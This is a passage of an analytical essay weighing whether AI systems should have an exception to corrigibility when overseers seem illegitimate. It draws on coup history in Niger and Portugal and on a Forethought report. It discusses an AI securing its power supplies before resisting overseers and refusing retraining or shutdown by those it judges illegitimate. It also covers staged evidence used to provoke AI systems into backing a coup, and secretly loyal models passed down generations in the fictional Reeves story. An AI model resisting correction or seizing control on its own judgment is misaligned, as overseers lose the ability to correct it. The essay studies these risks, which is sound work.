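Major Wanké's junta in Niger depended on foreign aid, which left it open to outside pressure. An AI depends on electricity, computers and people or machines to maintain them, so in principle its opponents could cut it off. But an AI that meant to resist its overseers would have to secure these supplies first, or the overseers would switch it off. By the time it held power, its opponents could no longer put pressure on it by cutting off its supplies.

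Rival officers are a constant danger to a coup leader, but copies of the same model might have no reason to compete with one another. Systems from other developers could act as rivals, which is another argument for having several providers, but they would be too weak to challenge the model if its developer were far ahead of the rest.

Crowds would probably have less influence too. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience could lose their force once AI can do the work of the people who walk out. Its report is about humans seizing power, but the same would be true if the AI itself were in charge.

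A general may also hold an election for fear of prison, but an AI faces no close equivalent. People could retrain it or shut it down, but under an exception for overseers it judges illegitimate, it would no longer have a duty to let them.

An AI that wanted only to restore elected government might need less pressure, because it would not want to rule. It would resemble the moderate plotter in Goemans's model, who gains from a fair election without standing in it. But the outcome would then depend on the AI having the values its developers intended, and developers want corrigibility because they cannot yet be sure that it does. Portugal's democracy did not depend on the officers' intentions in this way, because Costa Gomes, the parties and the voters resisted those who wanted to postpone the election or stay in charge.

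### Staged evidence

A publicly known exception would give people a reason to fake the conditions that trigger it. Forethought expects that military leaders could use AI to produce justifications that lead other AI systems to support their coup. A general who wanted to overthrow an elected president could show the systems forged evidence that the president had stolen the election, and systems that accepted the evidence would treat the coup as a defense of democracy.

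Human soldiers can be fooled too, but they can check what they hear because they live among the population, talk to their families and can see who is in the streets. Much of what an AI knows about its situation comes from text and data that other people supply. A plotter with his own copy of the model could also test forgeries in private until he found one that worked, which nobody could have done with the garrisons of northern Portugal.

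The harm depends on what the exception allows. Letting the AI seize control would give a forger the equivalent of an army. If the AI may only refuse to work, he can cause a stoppage, which would be serious in a hospital or an air-defence system but would not put him in power.

A legitimacy exception would also be hard to test, because developers would have to stage usurpations to see how a system reacted. Mowshowitz quotes a rule in the current Model Spec that GPT models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly says otherwise. This encourages caution in ordinary work, but if a model with a legitimacy exception treated every apparent usurpation as real, someone could provoke it into acting by faking one. A model that held back whenever it suspected a test would be safer against such fakes, but its behaviour in tests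 would reveal little about what it would do in a real crisis.

### An AI that obeys a usurper

Defenders of an exception can reply that obedience can also lead to disaster. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional scientist, Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government project to build superintelligent AI. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation of systems passes this loyalty on to the next, and the military unknowingly deploys them. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

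This is a strong argument against an AI that does whatever its overseer asks. But an early refusal could have stopped Reeves. His adviser could have refused to suggest the plan, and the research systems could have refused to insert the secret loyalty. Forethought recommends training systems to refuse such requests. The story also counts against private judgments of legitimacy, since Reeves starts by deciding that the officials above him cannot be trusted with what he has built.

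However, if the AI is corrigible, meaning that it does not resist retraining, its refusal can only delay a usurper who controls the training process. He can retrain it until it stops refusing. Forethought therefore relies heavily on people and institutions. It wants security measures that bind even senior executives, independent audits for secret loyalties, and a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The delay is valuable if it gives the people behind these safeguards time to act, but if they have already lost control, the AI will eventually work for the usurper.

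An exception might help in that situation if the AI judged correctly and could resist successfully. It would do nothing against a usurper who controlled training from the start, because he could build a system without the exception or teach it that he was the legitimate ruler. It would mainly protect against someone, such as a thief, who took over a finished model and had to use it as it was. But until the thief retrained the model, its refusal to work would already deny him most of what he hoped to gain.
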